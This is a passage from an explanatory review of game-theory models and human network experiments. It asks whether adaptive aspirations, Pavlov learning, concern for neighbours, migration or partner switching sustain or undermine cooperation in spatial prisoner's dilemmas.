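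These results depend on the threshold staying at 0. At τ = 2, a lone defector does no further damage only because its neighbours still earn 1, which is above the threshold. If their aspirations adapted, they would come to expect almost 4, and a payoff of 1 would make them defect, as they do at τ = 4.

### Judging one game at a time

Players could react after each game instead of adding up their payoffs. In Mossel and Roch's *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees*, pairs of neighbours meet at random times, play one game and apply Pavlov immediately. If both cooperated, they continue to cooperate. If only one did, both defect next time, and if both defected, both switch to cooperation.

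Full cooperation is the only state in which nobody ever changes strategy, and any finite connected network eventually reaches it. How long this takes depends on the network. Martin Dyer and others had earlier shown that n players in a ring need time of order n log n at most. If every player is linked to every other, the time grows at least in proportion to 1.1 to the power of n, which is about 14,000 for 100 players and a 42-digit number for 1,000.

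Cooperation can be just as slow to emerge on sparse networks. Mossel and Roch proved this for some trees, which are networks without loops. Their trees consist of a chain of hubs, each with many neighbours who have no other links. A defecting hub that meets a cooperating neighbour turns it into a defector and keeps defecting. The hub returns to cooperation only when it meets another defector. While fewer than about a third of a hub's neighbours defect, most of its meetings as a defector are with cooperators, so defection tends to spread again before it can die out.

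Players judge each game separately here but take the resulting strategy to whichever neighbour they meet next, so a player exploited by one neighbour may punish another. None of these theorems covers the square lattice, and all assume a fixed threshold between P and R.

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) modifies Pavlov to make it harder for persistent defectors to exploit. The modified version has a parameter for how forgiving players are. On a ring, cooperation emerges quickly if forgiveness is high, but takes exponentially long if it is low enough.

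### Caring about the neighbour's payoff

Players with *other-regarding preferences* want their neighbours to do well too. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, gave each player the following utility from a game:

(1 − Q) × own payoff + Q × neighbour's payoff

A player with Q = 0 is selfish. At Q = 1/2 it gives both payoffs equal weight, which the paper calls *fraternal*, and at Q = 1 it cares only about its neighbour. The table shows one player's utility in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5:

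| Own choice | Neighbour's choice | Q = 0 | Q = 1/4 | Q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever its neighbour does. At Q = 1/4 both choices are equally good, and above that, cooperating is better. At Q = 1/2 the two players get the same utility from every outcome, so the game is one of common interest.

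Concern for others changes which outcomes a player considers good, whereas an adaptive aspiration changes only how large the player's own payoff must be to satisfy it. At Q = 1/2, a player who exploits a cooperator would prefer mutual cooperation, even though exploitation gives it the highest possible payoff.

Szabó and Szolnoki's players have no aspiration level. They follow *myopic best response*, in which a randomly chosen player compares its current utility with what it would get from the other strategy if its neighbours kept theirs. The probability of switching follows the usual copying formula, with these two utilities replacing the two players' payoffs.

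Unlike a satisficing player, this player therefore has to know the payoff table and its neighbours' choices. "Myopic" means that the player ignores how its neighbours might react.

On a square lattice with little noise, the outcome depends on the values of T and S after the preferences have been taken into account. With R = 1 and P = 0, these are T* = (1 − Q)T + QS and S* = (1 − Q)S + QT:

| T* | S* | Outcome |
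|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Above 0 | Everyone cooperates |
| Above 1 | Above 0 | Cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard |
| Above 1 | Below 0 | Everyone defects |
| Below 1 | Below 0 | Everyone cooperates if T* − S* is below 1; everyone defects if it is above 1 |

Selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma always end up all defecting, so the lattice doesn't help them cooperate. Fraternal players all cooperate if T + S is below 2. Otherwise they form a chessboard of cooperators and defectors, which gives the highest total payoff in that case.

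In the weak prisoner's dilemma, T* is (1 − Q)b and S* is Qb. Any concern for others therefore rules out universal defection. Full cooperation requires Q above 1 − 1/b, which is 1/6 when b is 1.2 and about 0.41 when b is 1.7.

More concern for others isn't always better, because players at Q = 1 can harm each other through generosity. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the *lovers' dilemma* and illustrate it with O. Henry's story of a husband who sells his watch to buy combs for his wife, while she sells her hair to buy a fob for the watch. The dilemma occurs in games where cooperating with a defector gives the cooperator a higher payoff than the defector, so it doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where players with Q = 1 all cooperate.

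### When players can become selfish

All players in that model have the same fixed preferences. Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, let players change their character as well as their strategy. Each player is either egoistic or fraternal, and either cooperates or defects. At each update, a player picks one of these four combinations at random and adopts it with a probability that depends on how much utility the player would gain. The simulations used lattices with sides of 400 to 2,000 and a noise level of K = 0.25.

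Full cooperation no longer survives in a prisoner's dilemma. A player surrounded by cooperators gets a utility of 4 from cooperating, but 4T from becoming an egoist defector. For most prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the lattice settles into a chessboard pattern of egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators, so half the players cooperate. Everyone defects only if S is below −T.

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, each cooperator on the chessboard has a payoff of −2 and each defector has 6. The cooperators are still satisfied because their utility counts half of what the defectors gain from them and comes to 2. They would all be dissatisfied if they compared only their own payoffs with any aspiration above −2. The chessboard is better than universal defection, but its average payoff is only 2, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

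The comparison that keeps cooperators fraternal is also somewhat odd. A fraternal cooperator prefers its position to being an egoist only because it values the defectors' gains by fraternal standards. Real people may not be able to choose their feelings this way.

*Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) models competition between selfish and other-regarding players. In this model, cooperation increases with the weight that other-regarding players give to their neighbours' payoffs.

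### Best response without concern for others

Best response can support cooperation among selfish players in a milder dilemma. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) studied a *snowdrift game*, in which either of two players can do a job alone that gives both a benefit of b. The job costs 2. Two cooperators split this cost, while a lone cooperator bears all of it but still gains. Players can also choose an individual solution, which gives them b minus a cost between 1 and 2, whatever anyone else does.

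A player with one cooperating neighbour out of four earns 4b − 7 by cooperating, b by defecting, and 4 × (b − individual cost) by solving the problem alone. Cooperating earns the most if b is above 7/3 and the individual cost is above 7/4. In simulations on a 100 by 100 lattice with b below 3, these two thresholds largely determined whether cooperation became common. When b was below 7/3, cooperation appeared only as the individual cost approached 2.

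The limits depend on the number of neighbours:

| Neighbours | Benefit must exceed | Individual cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

Players with few neighbours can therefore cooperate even when the individual solution takes fairly little off their payoff, but only if cooperation brings a larger benefit. Once everyone has chosen the individual solution, Takesue's players have no reason to leave it, because they choose best responses and have no aspiration level that could make them dissatisfied enough to switch.

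### Could concern for others stop a cascade?

None of these preference models has an aspiration level, so they provide no direct answer. A calculation for Shi and colleagues' lattice suggests that concern for others would stop the usual trigger. Suppose b = 1.2, all players have Q = 1/2, and players use utility instead of payoff both for their aspirations and when copying. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 to each player, a game between a cooperator and a defector is worth 0.6 to both, and mutual defection is worth 0.

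A player with three defecting neighbours now gets 2.8 by cooperating and 0.6 by defecting. If the player's starting aspiration is 1.6, the player settles on cooperation. In the original model, neither strategy satisfied this player.

Rising aspirations would still use up slack. A cooperator whose utility is 4 loses 0.4 when a neighbour defects, compared with 1 for a selfish player, so the cooperator would stop tolerating the loss after 179 rounds instead of 88. But its utility would still be 3.6, compared with the defector's 2.4, so even when dissatisfied it would copy the defector only about once in 160,000 tries. A simulation would have to check whether this holds in a random mixture, and whether it holds if players can become selfish.

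### Moving away from bad neighbours

Dissatisfied players might also leave. In *Role of aspiration-induced migration in cooperation* (Yang, Wu and Wang, 2010), players occupy half the squares of a 100 by 100 grid. A player moves to a random adjacent empty square if its payoff is below its aspiration, which is a fixed amount per neighbour. Each player also copies the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours.

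At b = 1.5, cooperation was highest when aspirations were above 0.5 and up to 2/3 per neighbour, and no one cooperated above 2/3. For four neighbours, this range totals 2 to 2.67, which includes 2.4, the best value in Liu and colleagues' model without movement. An intermediate aspiration was also best on random, small-world and scale-free networks.

With an aspiration of 0.6, cooperation fell from 50% to 3% within 16 steps, then recovered to 30% by step 370 and 98% by step 3,000. Cooperators in clusters earn enough to stay. Defectors who gather earn little and leave, and when they meet a cluster they often copy a successful cooperator. If the aspiration is too low, hardly anyone moves, and if it is too high, cooperators move too often to form clusters.

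Moving does less harm to other cooperators than defecting does. When a cooperator leaves, its former neighbours lose a partner, but those whose remaining neighbours all cooperate still earn an average payoff of 1 per neighbour. If it defected instead, their average would fall. But when b was above 1.5, cooperation was highest if nobody moved, because movement made it easier for defectors to invade clusters of cooperators.

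Adaptation could disrupt this balance. If a cooperator averages 1 per neighbour and its aspiration starts at 0.6, the aspiration passes 2/3 after 19 rounds at h = 0.01, when cooperation in the simulation was only beginning to recover. But a player at the edge of a cluster who had always averaged 2/3 would still be satisfied, so a collapse isn't certain.

### Changing partners

Players who can cut links can leave a neighbour without moving. Li, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration-Based Partner Switching Boosts Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, start with a random network. After players have a chance to copy a neighbour, each dissatisfied player may replace one of its links with a link to a randomly chosen player. The further its payoff falls below the fixed aspiration level that all players share, the more likely it is to switch.

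Moderate aspirations again produced the most cooperation, and very high ones harmed it. Even replacing links at random gave more cooperation than a fixed network, so players didn't need to know who had defected. Cooperation increased further when players tended to drop their poorest partners, and fell when they tended to drop rich ones. Denser networks made cooperation harder.

Li and colleagues expect cooperation to suffer if defectors aspire to much more than cooperators do, because dissatisfied defectors would keep looking for new cooperators to exploit. They didn't simulate this. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, where dissatisfied players change strategy, higher aspirations among defectors help cooperation. Whether dissatisfaction helps or harms cooperation can therefore depend on how players are able to respond to it.

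### Strengthening and weakening links

A milder option is to keep every neighbour but give some of them less weight. *Aspiration-based coevolution of link weight promotes cooperation* (Shen, Chu and colleagues, 2018) tests this on a 100 by 100 lattice with the weak prisoner's dilemma. Each player gives each of its four neighbours a weight, which starts at 1 and can vary between 0 and 2. The weight rises by a set amount if the payoff from that neighbour reaches the player's fixed aspiration, and falls by the same amount if it doesn't. The player uses the weighted sum of its payoffs when deciding whether to copy a neighbour.

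The outcome changes abruptly with the aspiration. At b = 1.4 with steps of 0.5, everyone cooperated when the aspiration was 0.71b, and everyone defected when it was 0.72b. These values are 0.994 and 1.008, just below and just above the payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation. When the aspiration is above 1, cooperators weaken their links to one another, while defectors still strengthen their links to the cooperators they exploit.

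It is less obvious why the rule helps when the aspiration is below 1, since defectors then also strengthen links to their victims. One likely reason is that the weights take time to change. A defector among defectors lowers all its weights to 0. If one of these neighbours starts cooperating, the defector gains little from exploiting it for the first few rounds, but the new cooperator may already have strong links to the cooperators it used to exploit.

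This rule would also suit an aspiration that adapts to the average payoff per neighbour. A player that has always cooperated can never average more than 1, so an aspiration that starts below 1 stays there, and mutual cooperation always satisfies the player. In Shi and colleagues' model, as a cooperator's aspiration rises towards 1, a single defecting neighbour is enough to make it reject its whole situation. Under this rule, it would only weaken its link to that neighbour. Former defectors might be a problem, since their aspirations could still be above 1. Nobody seems to have simulated this version.

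### Treating neighbours differently

*Aspiration-driven co-evolution of cooperation with individual behavioral diversity* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related model that does have adaptive aspirations. Each player starts by using the same strategy with all four neighbours. If its payoff falls below its aspiration, it becomes a *link player*, which can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Once its payoff is at least its aspiration again, it returns to a single strategy, chosen at random with the probability of each strategy equal to the share of neighbours it was using that strategy with.

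The setting is close to that of Shi and colleagues, but aspirations start at 2 and adapt faster, at h = 0.1. Cooperation was very high for b below 1.1 and fell quickly between 1.1 and 1.6. Above 1.6, a small share of cooperators survived.

At b = 1.2, players in the surviving clusters earned 4 and came to aspire to 4, so any loss would leave them dissatisfied. Cooperators in this position set off the collapse in Shi and colleagues' model, but here link players surrounded the clusters and shielded them from defectors. A link player at the edge that loses a partner can respond to that partner alone and keep cooperating with the players behind it.

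This is the most direct evidence that cooperation can survive on a lattice even when cooperators have no slack. However, satisfied players in this model copy as readily as dissatisfied ones, so the model removes both the cascade's single strategy for all neighbours and its condition that players copy only when dissatisfied.

### Greedy players who can move

The best-known model that combines adaptive aspirations with movement is in Roca and Helbing's *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals* (2011). Its players use a generalized form of win-stay-lose-shift that requires only their own past payoffs, and they never copy anyone.

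Xia, Meloni and Moreno (2012), in *Effects of Environment Knowledge on Agglomeration and Cooperation*, set out the rule in detail and ran it with 5,000 players on a grid of 10,000 squares. Each player has up to eight neighbours and takes part in public goods games with them. A cooperator contributes 1 to each game, and everyone in the group receives an equal share of the contributions multiplied by r. The aspiration is

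α × best remembered payoff + (1 − α) × worst remembered payoff

where α is the player's *greediness*, between 0 and 1. A player that remembers payoffs between 2 and 10 aspires to 4.4 if α is 0.3 and to 8.4 if α is 0.8. A new best or worst payoff enters its memory immediately. Otherwise both memories move towards the current payoff by 1% of the gap in each round.

A dissatisfied player switches strategy with probability tanh(shortfall/8) and, independently, moves to a random empty square within a certain range with the same probability. Because the satisfaction test is slightly noisy, even players who earn what they aspire to sometimes reconsider.

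Xia and colleagues started their simulations with only defectors. With r = 5 and a greediness of 0.3, about 70% of the players eventually cooperated, and few of them moved in any round. The news report *Cooperation vs. Competition* (2011) describes the same pattern in Roca and Helbing's simulations, where most players ended up satisfied and rarely changed strategy or place.

### Moderate and rising greediness

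Roca and Helbing found that moderate greediness helps players form cooperative groups, and that evolution can select for it. If greediness keeps increasing, individuals earn more at first, but cooperation and social ties eventually break down.

This resembles the boom and collapse on Shi and colleagues' lattice, but there the rule for setting aspirations stays the same, and aspirations rise because payoffs have been good. In Roca and Helbing's model, aspirations follow payoffs at every level of greediness, and cooperation collapses only when players also start to demand a larger share of the best payoff they remember. Adapting to past payoffs is therefore not enough to destroy cooperation in a spatial model.

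How players remember payoffs may be part of the explanation. Suppose a player has earned 4 for so long that it aspires to almost 4, and its payoff then drops to 3. Under the usual rule with h = 0.01, its next aspiration is about 3.99. In Roca and Helbing's model, the worst remembered payoff immediately becomes 3, so the next aspiration is about 3.3 if greediness is 0.3 and 3.9 if it is 0.9.

Players also react weakly to small disappointments. After a shortfall of 1, this player has a 12% chance of switching in the first round. In later rounds the chance is about 4% per round with a greediness of 0.3 and 11% with 0.9. Moderately greedy players thus give their neighbours more time to change before switching themselves. In Shi and colleagues' model, any shortfall makes a player reconsider fully.

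Xia and colleagues then changed one part of the rule at a time:

| Change | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Aspirations also reflect the best and worst payoffs that neighbours remember | Little change |
| Players subtract their neighbours' average payoff from their own before comparing it with their aspiration | Large fall |
| The same subtraction, and players also become dissatisfied if their aspirations differ from their neighbours' | Even larger fall |
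| Dissatisfied players who move copy the most successful neighbour in the new place | Increase |

The second change is the closest any of these models comes to combining adaptive aspirations with regard for others, but it subtracts neighbours' payoffs from the player's own. To be satisfied, a player has to beat its neighbours' average by its full aspiration level, so a neighbour's success makes it less satisfied. Concern for a neighbour's welfare would instead add part of the neighbour's payoff.

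The last change matters for the suspicion that copying causes the collapse on the lattice. Copying didn't hurt cooperation here, even though aspirations adapted. But only players who had just moved copied anyone, and those who stayed switched strategy without looking at others. Players therefore copied much less than in Shi and colleagues' model, where copying is the only way to change strategy.

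### What remains untested

Each alternative interferes with the cascade at a different point:

| Response | What it removes | Aspirations in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlov with one total | Copying of successful defectors | Fixed |
| Concern for neighbours | The appeal of a defector's payoff | None |
| Partner switching | Having to keep a defecting neighbour | Fixed |
| Link weights | A single judgement of all four neighbours | Fixed |
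| Separate strategies | Retaliation against innocent neighbours | Adaptive |
| Moving, with greediness | Having to stay next to a defector, and most or all copying | Adaptive |

Stopping players from copying each other may not be enough to protect cooperation. Pavlov players don't copy, but on a lattice they still punish cooperators for what a defector did, and adaptive aspirations would make them do so more readily. Separate strategies for each neighbour and adjustable link weights address this problem more directly, because they let a player respond to a defector without reducing its cooperating neighbours' earnings.

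The two models with adaptive aspirations also differ from Shi and colleagues' model in too many ways for us to tell from comparing them what protects cooperation. Roca and Helbing's players can move, rarely react to small losses, and adjust quickly to a new worst payoff. Running their rule on a full lattice, where nobody can move, would separate the effect of moving from the effects of the other two differences.

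## Do people in network experiments behave as if their aspirations adapt?

The main experiments don't show that people's aspirations adapt. When people play a prisoner's dilemma with fixed neighbours, cooperation usually starts at 50% or 60% and falls to between 20% and 40%. Simulated players with an aspiration level reproduce much of this behaviour. But the only team that fitted such a model to people's individual choices used a fixed aspiration level. The only study that simulated both fixed and adaptive aspirations found that both were compatible with the experiments.

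### Large networks, little cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13 by 13 lattice with joined edges. Each player had eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and chose one action for all of them in every round. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and the other outcomes paid nothing. This is a weak prisoner's dilemma with temptation b of about 1.43. Players saw what each neighbour had done and earned in the previous round.

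More than half of the players cooperated at first, but cooperation settled near 20% after about 25 of the 47 rounds. The same people then played 60 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time, and cooperation stayed around 20%. In a final 58 rounds with fixed neighbours, it started at 32% and soon fell to about 20%. Keeping the same neighbours encouraged people to cooperate early on but made little lasting difference.

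Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) used the same payoffs with 1,229 high-school students in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They put 625 students on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds, cooperation on both networks fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. Simulations of players who copy each other had instead suggested that uneven networks are especially good for cooperation.

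The lattice in this experiment is close to that of Shi and colleagues, who also used four neighbours and the weak game. In their example with b = 1.2, clusters of cooperators are still growing at round 51 and collapse after round 100, whereas the students' cooperation declined from the start. Liu and colleagues' model with an aspiration fixed at 1.6 doesn't match the students either, since its cooperation level is about 0.7.

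Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments*, analysed the choices of 400 people on 4 by 4 lattices. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and the others got new ones after each round. Again, the fixed lattice did not promote cooperation.

### When a fixed network helps

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used unfavourable payoffs. In a well-known model of players who copy successful neighbours, selection favours cooperation only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues tested this on rings where each player had two, four or six neighbours. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

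In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, a ratio of 6 and two neighbours, cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds. It declined when players moved to new positions every round. A larger online experiment with 1,163 people and 15 rounds covered all nine combinations of ratio and number of neighbours. Cooperation stabilized in the second half of the game if the ratio was larger than the number of neighbours, and otherwise kept falling.

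For games that don't have a simple benefit and cost, the corresponding ratio is

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

With payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0, this is 17/3, or 5.67. The condition explains the decline on Grujić and colleagues' lattice, where players had eight neighbours, but not the decline in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that their high-school students may have experimented more.

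In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) chose payoffs of T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which meet the condition. Nine groups of 16 people played 50 rounds on 4 by 4 lattices. Going by Rand and colleagues' results, 45% to 60% of participants should have cooperated, but 30% to 40% did.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
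| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Above 50%, then about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 5.67 | 4, or 3.13 on average | About 60%, then about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | High and stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online, ratio above number of neighbours | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Stable in the second half |
| Rand and colleagues, online, other treatments | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | Still falling in the second half |
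| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | About 50%, then 30–40% |

The last result may be less of a contradiction than it looks. Players sometimes defect for no apparent reason, and this raises the ratio that cooperation needs. In Rand and colleagues' favourable treatments, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1% of the time. They calculate that, at that rate, players with four neighbours need a ratio above 4.99. Grujić and Lenaerts' ratio of 5 barely exceeds that, so slightly more unexplained defection would be enough to undermine cooperation.

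Rand and colleagues also mention a possible link to satisficing. If the benefit-to-cost ratio is larger than the number of neighbours, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns more than 0, the payoff when everyone defects. A player with a fixed aspiration just above 0 would therefore keep cooperating. For example, with two neighbours and a benefit of 60, the cooperator earns 60 − 20 = 40. With four neighbours and a benefit of 40, it earns 40 − 40 = 0 and is dissatisfied. This explanation works only if aspirations stay low.

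Ezaki and Masuda simulated rings of fixed-aspiration learners to imitate this experiment, and the advantage of keeping the same neighbours depended on the ratio in a similar way. A fixed aspiration can therefore explain both the positive result and most of the negative ones.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Many people in these experiments are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate more when others do. Grujić and colleagues found that this response depended on what the person had just done, a pattern they called *moody conditional cooperation*. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they reacted little to their neighbours or became slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated.

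In a simple version, a player who has just defected cooperates with a constant probability q. A player who has just cooperated does so again with probability

u + vx

where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and u and v are constants. Cimini and Sánchez list five experiments with this pattern, including one with visitors to a fair in Barcelona aged 17 to 87.

In the first part of their experiment, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 players as moody conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and three as people who always or mostly cooperated. By the last part, the number of conditional cooperators had dropped to 91 and the number of defectors had risen to 69. In the simulations of *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a mixture of these types cooperated equally often on very different networks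 and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then found the same result with real people.

### How a fixed aspiration produces the pattern

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* offers an explanation in which players don't know what their neighbours have done. Each player adjusts a single probability of cooperating using Masuda and Nakamura's version of Bush–Mosteller learning, but with a fixed aspiration level. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, averaged over four neighbours, and players take the opposite of the action they intended 20% of the time.

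The following table works through one round with an aspiration of 0.5 and a sensitivity of β = 0.4. The example assumes that the defector had intended to cooperate with probability 0.2 and the cooperator with probability 0.5, because people who have just defected tend to be less inclined to cooperate.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's payoff | Its chance of cooperating next | Defector's payoff | Its chance of cooperating next |
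|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44% | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 53% | 2 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 61% | 3 | 23% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 68% | 4 | 21% |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 5 | 21% |

A cooperator with no cooperating neighbours is dissatisfied, and each additional cooperating neighbour makes it more satisfied and more likely to cooperate again. A defector earns at least 1, so it is always satisfied and becomes even less likely to cooperate. Since its probability of cooperating was already low, its neighbours make little difference.

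Ezaki and colleagues compared their simulations with the published patterns from several experiments but did not fit the model to individual choices. In the simulations, the pattern appeared when the aspiration was between S (0) and P (1) and β was not too small. It persisted when up to half of the players always defected. It disappeared when the aspiration was 2, which is in Pavlov's range. At that level, a player whose neighbours had all defected was more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people do.

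### Would an adaptive aspiration do the same?

Ezaki and colleagues didn't test adaptive aspirations, but their payoffs suggest that these would not produce moody conditional cooperation. Two neighbours earn 2 between them if both defect and at least 5 otherwise, so the average payoff per game is above 1 whenever anyone cooperates. If 30% of players cooperate at random, it is about 1.8. Adaptive aspirations would on average approach the average payoff, which is outside the range that produces this pattern. Many players would then be dissatisfied with mutual defection and return to cooperating.

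If people learn in roughly this way, their moody behaviour is some evidence against fast adaptation. Slow adaptation is much harder to rule out. With h = 0.01, an aspiration that started at 0.5 would need about 50 rounds at a payoff of 1.8 to pass 1, and most of these experiments ended sooner.

In Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, cooperation was about 30% with a fixed aspiration and 20% with an adaptive one. They considered both results compatible with the experiments and did not test which fitted better. The cooperation level can't show which kind of aspiration people have, because Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues observed about 30% and Grujić and colleagues about 20%.

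Ezaki and colleagues raised the more basic objection that moody conditional cooperation is built into this model. Its players use the formula u + vx from the start and adjust u and v by the same rule in response to the same payoffs. Each adjustment brings them closer together. Once u and v are equal, the probability of cooperating again is u(1 + x), so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators is twice as likely to cooperate as one surrounded by defectors. The pattern therefore appears whenever cooperation survives.

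### Fitting learners to individual choices

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) fitted several models to the choices of 200 students in Japan. The students played in groups of four, a much simpler setting than a lattice. Half of them kept the same partners for 20 rounds, while the others got new ones every round. They played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player received 25 yen and could pay 5 yen per partner to give each of them 10. They also played a public goods game, in which they chose how much of the 25 yen to contribute.

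One of the models was Bush–Mosteller learning with a fixed aspiration. Another was *Roth–Erev learning*, in which players keep a score for each action based on what it has earned and have no aspiration level. Horita and colleagues compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, but only values in the same column can be compared:

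| Model | Dilemma, same partners | Dilemma, new partners | Public goods, same partners | Public goods, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush–Mosteller, fixed aspiration | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth–Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

Learning from payoffs explained the students' behaviour at least as well as moody conditional cooperation did, except in the public goods game where partners stayed the same. But the results don't show that people need an aspiration level to learn, because Roth–Erev learning, which doesn't use one, did about as well.

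The estimated aspiration was also strangely low. It was below the lowest possible payoff in both games, so every outcome satisfied the players. They became more likely to repeat whatever they did, especially after a high payoff. An aspiration that follows payoffs could not stay that low for long, because every payoff would raise it.

This is weaker evidence against adaptation than it seems, because Horita and colleagues estimated one set of parameters for all 100 people in each treatment. If some people mostly cooperate and others mostly defect, a model that treats them as identical can reproduce this only by making everyone stick to their habits, which a very low aspiration does. Estimates for each person might be quite different.

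The pattern also differed from that on the large networks. With the same partners, students cooperated more when others had cooperated, even after defecting themselves. Their own last action mainly changed their overall level of cooperation.

The studies disagree on where a fixed aspiration would lie. Cimini and Sánchez put it between P and R, Ezaki and colleagues between S and P, and Horita and colleagues below S. None of them fitted both a fixed and an adaptive aspiration to the same choices, so it is unknown which would describe people better.

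### Imitation, reciprocity and confusion

Simple imitation explains the experiments poorly. Grujić and colleagues found that over 70% of actions matched those of the most successful player in the neighbourhood. But with only two possible actions, many matches occur by chance, and randomly rearranging the players gave similar percentages. In the questionnaires, nobody said they had imitated the best neighbour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also showed players their neighbours' earnings, and differences in earnings did not predict what the players did next.

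People also do things that pure copying doesn't allow. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation about 16% of the time, although they had no cooperator to copy. Strict Pavlov players would always switch here, so that rule doesn't describe people well either.

Grujić and Lenaerts did find some evidence of imitation. They let 80 players see their neighbours' earnings and showed the other 64 only their neighbours' actions. The distribution of cooperation did not differ significantly between the two treatments, but a more detailed analysis suggested that players who saw earnings cooperated slightly less. That analysis treated the 7,200 decisions as independent although each player made 50 of them, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. Players who saw earnings also tended to switch to a more successful neighbour's action,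 especially when the gap in earnings was large. This could be copying, but players who aspire to their neighbours' payoffs and switch when they earn less would often make the same choice.

Reciprocity is a stronger rival explanation. A player's payoff in a round depends only on its own action and the number of cooperating neighbours, so someone who reacts to payoffs can look exactly like someone who reacts to neighbours' behaviour. Changing partners every round can help tell them apart. A learner who attends only to its own payoffs would react to them in the same way, while a reciprocator would have less reason to respond because the people who cooperated are gone. When partners changed in the prisoner's dilemmas of Grujić and colleagues and of Horita and colleagues, people largely stopped responding to others' cooperation, which favours reciprocity. In Horita and colleagues' public goods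 game, however, some of the response remained.

Another alternative explanation is that people balance self-interest against doing what others do. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) applies this idea to the data of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues.

Confusion about the rules may explain part of the early cooperation. In Grujić and colleagues' experiment, the share of cooperators in the first round fell from over 50% to 32% once people had experience. But moody conditional cooperation became clearer in the last part of the experiment, when a pattern caused by confusion should have faded. Horita and colleagues also checked before each game that everyone understood the payoffs.

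### Has anyone seen the predicted collapse?

None of these experiments reports the sequence Shi and colleagues' model predicts, in which long cooperation raises players' expectations and a small loss then triggers defection that spreads. In most of them, cooperation declined too early for players to get used to high payoffs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the slow part of the decline to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors. This resembles *grim* behaviour, in which a player who has suffered a defection never cooperates again, and it doesn't require rising expectations.

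Rand and colleagues' laboratory experiment, where cooperation lasted, was the best opportunity to see a collapse. A cooperator there earned 100 points if both neighbours cooperated and 40 if one defected. If its aspiration started at 0 and it kept earning 100, it would stop tolerating a defecting neighbour after ten rounds with h = 0.05, but only after 51 with h = 0.01. Average cooperation did not decline significantly over the experiment's 50 rounds.

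This is evidence against fast adaptation combined with strong reactions to disappointment, but it doesn't rule out a slow process. A collapse in a single group also might not show in the average. Each group had only about eight people, so a defection could not spread far.

Other experiments have looked at how behaviour spreads without measuring expectations. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that selfishness was contagious even when people could change partners, and suggested that cooperators were retaliating. Cooperation may not spread in the same way, as Suri and Watts (2011) found no positive contagion on fixed networks in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. Retaliation can spread defection whether or not anyone's aspiration has risen, so contagion alone doesn't support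 the aspiration model.

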